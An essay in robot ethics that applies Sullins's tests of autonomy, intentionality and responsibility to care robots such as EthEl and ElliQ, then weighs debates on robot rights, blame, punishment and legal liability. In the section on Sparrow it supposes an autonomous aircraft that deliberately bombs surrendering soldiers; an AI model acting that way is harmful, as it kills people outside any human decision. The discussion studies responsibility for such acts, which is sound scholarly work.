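Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, describe a later eldercare robot that can do more. It can charge its battery, remind a patient, engage with a patient, warn one who refuses medication, notify an overseer or look for a task. It tracks ten facts, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has been still for too long. Its seven duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, prevent harm, do good, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, respect autonomy and prevent immobility.

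When it is time for a reminder, reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments, −1 for readiness and −1 for doing good. Charging scores −1, +1 and −1 on the same three. Both actions score 0 for everything else, so their totals are equal, but the robot's learned principle picks the reminder. Warning the patient scores −1 for autonomy, and notifying the overseer scores −2. Scoring them differently seems an improvement on EthEl, which decided when to report someone by using a rule about trying again. Trying to persuade Mrs Reed keeps the matter between her and the robot, whereas an e-mail brings in her doctor. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) implemented the approach in a simulated robot and a real one.

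No operator steers either robot, so both are autonomous on the loose reading. The strict reading is harder to satisfy. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) argues that machines should not make decisions about which ethicists disagree. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a robot decides only matters on which experts already agree. EthEl has only 18 cases, so people could check every answer before switching it on. The later robot has so many combinations of scores that its makers may never have considered most of them. More of its behaviour is therefore not settled in advance, though the makers still chose the duties, the scores and the examples.

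Visitors would probably say that EthEl was worried about Mrs Reed, which is enough for the loose version of the intentionality test. But we can already predict what it will do about her tablet from the four conditions and the scores, so saying that it is worried adds nothing to the prediction. The Andersons gave their robot an explicit principle partly so that it could justify its behaviour. Oddly, the easier the robot's behaviour is to justify, the less we need to mention its intentions.

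Having clear principles should not by itself make a robot fail, since a conscientious nurse may have them too. But the nurse does much more with her principles than remind and report. She would telephone the doctor if an e-mail bounced, and ask for a liquid if the tablets were too big to swallow. If EthEl found such alternatives without anyone having listed them, describing what it was trying to achieve would start to help us predict things that we could not predict from the four conditions.

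EthEl does best on the loose version of the responsibility test, because its program contains scores for duties, and they determine what it does.

But to pass the strict test, EthEl must understand what it owes the patient. Suppose the doctor mistakenly enters ten times the usual dose and Mrs Reed refuses it because it looks wrong. A good nurse would check the prescription and thank her. EthEl would record a refusal and, once the harm score was high enough, report her to the doctor.

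The later method includes a way to correct its principles, but the robot does not use it on the ward. Anderson and Anderson describe GenEth, a program that learns a principle through a dialogue with ethicists. If two cases have the same scores but the ethicists want different answers, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicists must then add a morally relevant feature they had left out or use a finer scale. This is a good way to discover a missing duty, but it relies on the ethicists to recognise what is missing. A robot that understood its role would sometimes have to do this itself while looking after a patient.

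The Andersons do not claim that their robots are responsible for what they do. *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent* (Anderson, Anderson and Anderson) counts robots with ethical principles as ethical agents but holds their human designers responsible. In their part of the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons explain that these machines lack the qualities that make humans responsible. They are glad of this, because they do not want the machines to be able to act unethically. So by "ethical agent" they mean something that can work out and do what is right, while Sullins means something that we can also hold to its duties. EthEl could be an ethical agent in the Andersons' sense and fail all the strict versions of Sullins's tests.

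In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Amanda Sharkey (2017) is more worried about the word "ethical", which she notes researchers often apply to robots whose behaviour has more to do with safety. This seems less true of EthEl than of a robot that only avoids collisions, because EthEl weighs a patient's autonomy against harm. But EthEl receives these considerations as numbers, so it does not have to notice that Mrs Reed is frightened or work out that her fear makes her refusal less free.

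### ElliQ, a companion that talks

ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people at home, is much better placed to notice such things because users talk to it. Recent versions use a large language model for conversation. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes a device that looks like a desk lamp beside a touch screen. ElliQ can keep track of the user's medications by itself, notify a caregiver if the user is not feeling well, and offer to set up a phone or video call. It cannot access or manage financial data, even if the user asks.

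ElliQ keeps track of medications without an operator, so it is autonomous on the loose reading. But humans take over whenever the matter is serious. The caregiver decides what to do about a notification, and the user decides whether to accept the offer of a call. The main moral decision left to ElliQ is whether to notify the caregiver.

On the strict reading, whether that decision is ElliQ's own depends on how ElliQ reaches it. Suppose a user, Mr Okafor, says his legs feel like somebody else's. ElliQ might notify his daughter because its makers put "legs" on a list of warning words, or because its language model inferred from the whole conversation that he could be having a stroke. Mr Okafor and his daughter could not tell these cases apart, but in the first the makers had already made the decision, and in the second they had left much of it open. An assessor would have to inspect the software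 or try phrases unlikely to be on any list.

A trial could help an assessor apply the three tests if it recorded how often ElliQ detected that someone was unwell, how often a person noticed first, and how often a caregiver looked into a notification and found nothing wrong. It would also need to record whether staff ever reviewed notifications before ElliQ sent them, because that would make ElliQ more like a robot that waits for an operator's approval. Figures for loneliness or daily use would show whether people liked ElliQ and benefited from it, but they would not help with any of the tests.

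ElliQ has no face, but Berlinger et al. call it "she" because of its voice and persona, though they use "it" for social robots in general. A robot can therefore raise the worry about deception without having fur or large eyes. A machine that asks how you slept and remembers your answer may seem to care more than Paro does, so ElliQ can easily pass the loose version of the intentionality test.

The result is uncertain on the strict reading. "It is trying to keep Mr Okafor well" would be a good description if ElliQ suggested that he sit down, asked whether he had taken his tablets, offered to call his daughter, and found another way to get help when he said no. But if ElliQ acts when Mr Okafor complains of dizziness and not when he jokes about it, "it responds in the tone people use with it" may be the better description.

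ElliQ has no access to its user's bank details, with which a dishonest companion could do a great deal of damage. The fact that it never misuses them is therefore not evidence of honesty or a sense of duty. We learn more about the honesty of a nurse who has the key to a patient's drawer and never takes anything.

How a robot handles confidences would be a better test. *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) discusses the tensions that a care robot can create between older people, professional carers and relatives when it monitors the older person. Suppose Mr Okafor tells ElliQ that he fell in the bathroom and asks it not to tell his daughter. A robot that always told her, or never did, would be following a policy, whereas one that understood what it owed him might ask whether he had hit his head, keep quiet about a harmless slip and, if he started to sound confused,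 tell him that it was going to call someone.

The same understanding would matter if somebody else gave the orders. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* points out that a care robot should follow its users' instructions but also tell an intruder from a concerned neighbour who has heard a fall. If Mr Okafor is on the floor and the neighbour asks what happened, the robot would be wrong to keep his medical history private if that delayed help. It would also be wrong to share that history with a salesman at the door who asked in the same words.

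ElliQ could therefore move closer to a full pass without any change to its body. It would need to make these distinctions reliably in cases its makers had not prepared it for, and the assessor would need evidence that its decisions came from the language model rather than a list of triggers. If the evidence showed fixed triggers, ElliQ would be closer to Pearl, despite its better voice.

### Doing a nurse's tasks and holding a nurse's responsibilities

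Even a robot that did all of a nurse's tasks perfectly might not have a nurse's responsibilities. When a human nurse asks a student to take a patient's temperature, the nurse remains responsible for the patient's care. She has to decide whether the student can do the task, notice if the reading makes no sense, and act on it. A robot could take over one task after another in this way without ever becoming responsible for the patient's care.

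Aimee van Wynsberghe's account of care helps explain what the list of tasks leaves out. In *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), she treats care as a practice in which people attend to somebody's needs, take responsibility for meeting them, do so competently and respond to how the person receives the care. When a nurse lifts a patient out of bed, for example, the two also look at each other, touch and build trust. A robot may lift the patient more safely than a nurse but leave out much of what made the lift an act of care.

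This shows that an assessor should judge the whole practice, though it leaves open whether a robot could provide what is missing. A robot that brings Mrs Reed her tablets on time has done the task, but a nurse might also have noticed that she had stopped eating, asked her why and told the doctor. On van Wynsberghe's view, the robot has not replaced the nurse's visit, and it passes the strict responsibility test only if it does something comparable.

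Van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins later drew a similar distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Their example, as the Andersons recount it, is Corti, a program that advises a person about the risk that a caller is having a heart attack. The situation is very serious, but the human makes the final decision. ElliQ is in much the same position once it has notified a caregiver. Before that, it has more of a role, because the caregiver may not know there is a decision to make unless ElliQ notifies them.

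Sparrow and Sparrow also feared that robots would reduce older people's human contact, even if they only took over chores. A cleaner who vacuums the bedroom may be the only person who chats to a resident that day. The Andersons' later robot has a duty to avoid leaving patients without interaction, but it can apparently fulfil this duty by engaging with them itself, so it could do so while they saw fewer and fewer people. A nurse who realised that she had become a patient's only visitor would see that more of her own visits could not solve the problem, and might ring the family.

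In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey worried that robots could deceive the people they look after, reduce their human contact, invade their privacy, restrict their liberty and make them feel like objects. They also thought that robots could help, for instance by making people less dependent on others. Many of the dangers arise when a robot does one task without regard for anything else. A robot that stops a man from going outside keeps him safe but also confines him. To hold a nurse's responsibilities, it would have to recognise that it owed him freedom as well as safety, and that he could rightly demand a reason for what it had done.

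No machine in the table passes all three tests on the strict reading. Sullins's 2006 verdict therefore still holds for them, though less securely for ElliQ than for the others.

| Machine | Autonomous? | Intentional? | Responsible? | What would change the strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paro | Loose: yes. Strict: no moral decisions to make | Loose: yes, to some residents. Strict: no, it responds to touch and sound | No on either reading: it has a role but no apparent sense of duty | Noticing distress and getting help |
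| Pearl | Loose: yes. Strict: no, engineers set the trade-offs | Loose: yes. Strict: no, a schedule explains the reminders | Loose: yes. Strict: no | Dealing with needs outside its schedule |
| EthEl | Loose: yes. Strict: no, people can check all 18 answers in advance | Loose: yes. Strict: no, four conditions predict its choices | Loose: yes, its duty scores move it to act. Strict: no, it cannot question the prescription | Finding out why a patient refuses, and challenging a doctor's mistake |
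| The Andersons' later robot | Loose: yes. Strict: partly, since it faces many more combinations | Loose: yes. Strict: probably not, for the same reason as EthEl | Loose: yes. Strict: no, ethicists have to supply any missing duty | Recognising a duty that nobody gave it |
| ElliQ | Loose: yes. Strict: depends on whether the model or a fixed trigger decides to notify | Loose: yes. Strict: uncertain until someone varies the wording | Loose: yes. Strict: not shown | Handling confidences and conflicting requests well in unfamiliar cases |

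## What a positive or negative verdict would justify

Suppose the lifeguard robot improves until it passes all three tests on the strict reading. The hotel will want to know whether the manager may still sell the robot or wipe its memory. It will also want to know whether the robot is to blame if a child drowns, and whether the manager is any less to blame than before. Sullins holds that a full moral agent has both duties and rights, but his tests support the duties much better than the rights.

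### Do moral agents have rights?

A robot can do wrong only if it can act on its own decisions. On the usual view, we can wrong it only if things can go well or badly *for the robot*. The three tests cover the first condition but not the second, so an assessor might spend months watching how the robot treats swimmers without learning whether anything matters to it.

A person can also have one of the two properties without the other. A nursing-home resident with severe dementia may no longer have any duties, but somebody who hits her still wrongs her. Sullins remarks that merely autonomous things cannot credibly claim an adult's rights. Taken literally, this would apply to the resident too. He also thinks that a robot with a finer sense of responsibility than ours might have a higher moral status. If protection rose with agency, a conscientious robot nurse would have a stronger claim to be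 rescued from a fire than its patient would.

Some rights follow from duties. If a robot has a duty to guard the swimmers at a pool, the manager should not order it away to carry suitcases, and parents should tell it which children cannot swim. A human nurse has rights of this kind, and Sullins began by asking whether a robot would have them too. But these rights exist for the swimmers' sake, so they give the manager no reason to keep the robot when the pool closes for good.

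A more ambitious argument is that agency itself deserves respect. A footnote in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard as an example of someone who ties moral consideration to moral agency. Sullins would have trouble adopting this view because it comes from Kant, for whom a moral agent gives the moral law to itself, whereas Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent even if it only appears to have beliefs about its duties.

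It seems better to separate the question of whether a robot is morally responsible from the question of what protections it is owed, as the philosopher Christian List does. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) reports his argument that an AI system could be morally responsible if it could make moral judgements about its options and act on them, obtain the information it needed, and control its choices. But List denies it the full range of protections as long as it lacks conscious experience. On this view, the lifeguard robot could have duties to the swimmers without being owed the same protections as they are.

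### Arkin's objection and the guard dog

Arkin objected that Sullins's view needlessly complicates the assignment of blame. After a drowning, people already have to consider the manager, the manufacturer and the engineers who tested the robot. Sullins replied by comparing today's robots with guard dogs, whose owners bear most of the blame.

A robot that fails the tests is like a savage dog kept beside a playground. We hold the owner responsible for keeping it there, and we don't hold the dog responsible for what it does. A robot that passed all three tests would be more like a human guard. If a lifeguard lets a child drown because he is reading his messages, we blame him. If the hotel knew he was careless, we also blame the hotel, and neither is less to blame because the other is at fault too.

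Arkin is therefore right that a positive verdict adds another party to judge, but it need not excuse anyone. The manager might have a better excuse if the robot had worked perfectly for years, but that excuse depends on the robot's reliability, and a fire alarm with a perfect record would provide the same one. The verdict also doesn't change who pays compensation, because the robot has no money.

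### Must the robot be able to suffer?

Someone might agree that the robot acted wrongly but think it makes no sense to hold it responsible, because nobody can punish it. Robert Sparrow (2007) uses this idea in *Killer Robots* to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He says that in a just war we must be able to hold somebody responsible for each death, because we owe our enemies at least that much respect. He considers three candidates for this responsibility.

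- *The programmers.* They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Also, the more autonomous it is, the more its choices can depart from what they predicted or encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- *The commanding officer.* An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choices.
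- *The machine.* Holding it responsible makes sense only if we can at least imagine punishing it, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. Frustrating its goals is not enough. Its suffering would have to matter so much that we would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever meet this last condition. If one did, he says, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would defeat the purpose of building it. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not fully understand what they are doing. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

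If Sparrow is right about punishment, we can infer rights from responsibility, because anything responsible can suffer and we can wrong anything that can suffer. But this would not help Sullins, because a robot that feels nothing would then not be responsible, however well it does on the three tests.

The argument about the officer is the least convincing part of Sparrow's case. We do blame commanders who send children into battle, and we blame them for killings that they did not order. A person's lack of control over something does not excuse his choice to release it. Sparrow could reply that this only blames the officer for the release, whereas a dead soldier's family deserves an answer about this particular death. But "he sent out a weapon that he knew might do this" seems to be an answer, and it fits Sullins's point about owners and operators.

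Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller question whether someone must be to blame for every death that looks wrongful. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, explains that they would permit robots in war if the robots endangered civilians less than a human army would and engineers had made the risk as low as they could. Some deaths would then be nobody's fault. The essay compares this to a bridge that collapses in the worst rain in 1,000 years, when engineers had rightly built it for the worst in 500. It objects that the same reasoning would excuse a well-trained soldier who commits a war crime. The objection is fair if the robot can choose to do wrong, but not if it only mistakes a white flag for something else.

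The essay's own answer to Sparrow is that blame does not require suffering. Its example is a hypothetical military robot with "machine guilt", an internal state that represents what the robot did wrong and how serious it was, and that changes how the robot acts in future. This state need not be painful. One purpose of blame is to tell wrongdoers that they acted wrongly and get them to acknowledge it, and these robots could acknowledge it. People could also disable or destroy them to express condemnation. If we punish humans to teach, deter or condemn, the essay argues, we could treat robots this way for the same reasons. If we punish only because we enjoy hurting offenders, we should be suspicious of the practice anyway.

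This is persuasive about blame but less so about punishment. Destroying a robot teaches it nothing, and the essay admits that engineers could build robots that corrected themselves as soon as somebody told them they had done wrong. Punishing such robots would achieve little except satisfying onlookers. Sparrow concedes in a note that punishment which aims to reform offenders may not need to make them suffer. His condition is therefore most plausible to people who think offenders should suffer because they deserve it, and they have the best reason to say that a robot without feelings can never be fully responsible.

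Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to be. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, present a prototype advisory system for settling responsibility before a mission.

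The verdict would affect whether a person can take over responsibility for what a robot does. Behdadi and Munthe point out that if blame depends on what each agent deserves, declaring yourself responsible for another moral agent's act cannot make that agent any less responsible. A general could answer for a robot that fails the tests, much as an owner answers for a dog. If the robot passes, the general could promise to accept the penalty for its crimes but could not take over its guilt.

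### Responsibility without moral agency

Stahl (2006), in *Responsible computers?*, tries to avoid the question of agency. He thinks that people ascribe responsibility to bring about socially desirable results, usually through sanctions. The traditional conditions, such as knowledge, freedom and emotion, matter because sanctions would not work on people without them. Computers do not meet these conditions. But Stahl suggests that if ascribing responsibility to a computer would still produce good results, we should do it and call it *quasi-responsibility*, to avoid implying that the computer is responsible in the usual sense.

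Stahl's example is a multinational company's planning software, which helps decide who keeps a job. It took an enormous number of working hours to build, and nobody can trace its decisions to particular people. Society could hold the software itself quasi-responsible and "sentence" it to death by forbidding its use. Stahl accepts that this would ultimately affect shareholders, managers and users, and he insists that it should not excuse humans from responsibility.

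The label "quasi-responsible" seems to add little. A regulator can withdraw a dangerous drug without applying any such label, even before anyone has worked out whose mistake made it dangerous. The label might even do harm if it let a company avoid blame by saying that the responsible machine had already been switched off. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether, if social value decides who is responsible, we should hold infants responsible whenever it would be useful. Stahl can reply that quasi-responsibility applies only to computers and other non-humans, but then usefulness is not the only criterion.

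Gogoshin makes the bolder claim that some robots could be responsible in the ordinary sense. Gogoshin starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of practices such as resentment and praise, and asks what people are responding to when they engage in these practices. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, so he is less likely to do it again. But it need not make him care about promises, since he may only want to avoid being resented. We also rarely ask about people's motives when they behave well.

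Gogoshin concludes that our practices of holding people responsible encourage and detect only the ability to follow moral norms reliably. A robot with that ability would also be responsible, and would belong to the moral community as Strawson understood it. Gogoshin does not infer that the robot would have the rights people may have because they are sentient or are persons.

However, our practices seem more sensitive to motives than this. If the man had missed the move because he was taking his mother to hospital, his friend would stop resenting him on finding out, even though he still hadn't helped. Gogoshin accepts that we ask for reasons after wrongdoing but says that the answers are unreliable. That is a good reason to think we often get motives wrong, but not that we judge only behaviour.

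The view also has an odd consequence. Gogoshin holds that adults who keep breaking moral norms, even though others treat them as responsible, lack the capacity that makes someone responsible. Hart's sea captain, who was drunk every night of the voyage, might then be less responsible than a robot that is sober because it cannot drink.

Gogoshin's practical proposal does not depend on whether a robot passes the tests, because victims would need recourse either way. Since a robot cannot feel guilt, people who are angry with it may get no satisfaction from blaming it. Gogoshin therefore suggests "alternative accountability structures", institutions that take responsibility for wrongdoers who cannot take it themselves and give victims some recourse. After a drowning at the hotel, such an institution might find out what happened, compensate the parents and require changes to the robot.

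### What follows if the robot fails?

A negative verdict seems simply to leave people responsible. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research, has a principle that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents" and that people should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, as far as is practicable. The principle agrees with Sullins's remark about guard dogs if it is read as a rule about whom to blame for today's robots, but it contradicts him if it is read as a claim about every possible robot.

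Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, welcomes the principle but objects that it is stated without reasons and does not specify which jobs robots should have. She also thinks existing law is not enough. Britain's Human Rights Act, for instance, does not explicitly protect old people from being left almost entirely in the care of robots.

Sharkey gives a biological reason for the principle. She follows the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the chemistry of attachment in mammals. Mammals avoid pain and look after themselves, and hormones such as oxytocin extend this concern to their young and kin. They also feel a kind of social pain when others exclude or disapprove of them, and humans internalise the standards of their group. A robot has no such concern for itself. It would not mind if somebody took off one of its wheels, so Sharkey doubts that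 it could care about anyone else. On her account, moral agency develops from being a moral patient.

Like Sparrow but unlike Sullins, Sharkey has a way to get from agency to rights, and she too uses it to doubt that robots are agents. But an account of how mammals became moral does not show that nothing could become moral in another way. Her other reason for scepticism was that in 2017 there were no convincing examples of robots with a general understanding of right and wrong. The best examples were machines like Alan Winfield's, which could stop another robot from rolling into a hole but sometimes hesitated when two needed saving. This reason is much weaker now that language models discuss unfamiliar moral cases about as well as ordinary people do, although a robot still has to notice the problem and act on it.

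In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Sharkey prefers to respond to the shortcomings of robots by keeping them out of roles that demand moral judgement, rather than by trying to build more ethical ones. Moral judgement is needed where the right decision is unclear and depends on understanding a social situation, as when a teacher decides whether to punish a child or a carer decides whether to stop somebody from doing something risky. Even a robot bartender might need it to decide whom to stop serving, though a cash machine does not need it to pay out the right amount.

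This advice is sensible for robots that judge badly, but it depends on how well they judge, not on whether they are moral agents. A robot might fail the autonomy test because its makers had settled every important decision in advance, and still make better decisions than a tired carer. Many moral agents, on the other hand, should not be nurses. Passing Sullins's tests would not be enough reason for the hotel to use a robot, just as being a responsible adult is not enough reason to hire someone as a lifeguard.

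Another of Sharkey's reasons would hold even if robots judged well. She cites Christof Heyns, who argued as a United Nations expert in 2013 that people have a right to have other humans make life-and-death decisions about them. Sharkey would extend this idea to decisions that restrict people's freedom. If this right exists, a positive verdict would not remove it, because a robot that is a moral agent is still not human.

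### Which practices should include machines?

Behdadi and Munthe find the existing debate of little practical use. They would replace the search for the conditions of moral agency with the question of how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume it. Their answer would depend on the value of a machine's task, the harm the machine might do and the effects on human relationships. For very advanced machines, they suggest that a growing child, to whom we gradually give more responsibility, may be a better model than Sullins's dog.

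This change of question is useful, but the tests are still needed because each practice works only if certain things are true of the machine. The table gives examples for the lifeguard robot.

| Practice | What the robot would need | Do the three tests look for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking it to account for what it did | Explanations that match what produced the action | Yes, in a strict test of responsibility |
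| Letting it refuse improper orders | The ability to tell an improper order from an odd one | Yes, in a strict test of responsibility |
| Blaming it | A decision of its own, and the ability to respond to criticism | Mostly |
| Making it pay compensation | Money or insurance | No |
| Protecting it for its own sake | A welfare of its own | No |

Behdadi and Munthe warn of a *demarcation problem*. Any criterion for including someone in a practice may either exclude some humans who belong in it or let in some machines. They are unsure how serious this is. We can protect a toddler without blaming her, and question a robot without giving it a vote, so the problem seems less serious if we consider one practice at a time.

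### Where the law puts liability

Legislators have begun to settle some of these practices without a theory of moral agency. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed to do the same and to declare AI systems nonsentient. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, including a company. A state can therefore deny a robot this status without taking a position on whether the robot can do wrong.

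Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, those who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody cannot defend themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Neither measure makes an AI system itself liable.

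In a Californian court, then, the hotel could not escape liability by proving that its robot had passed the autonomy test. This partly answers Arkin, and it follows Asaro's recommendation to address legal liability before moral agency.
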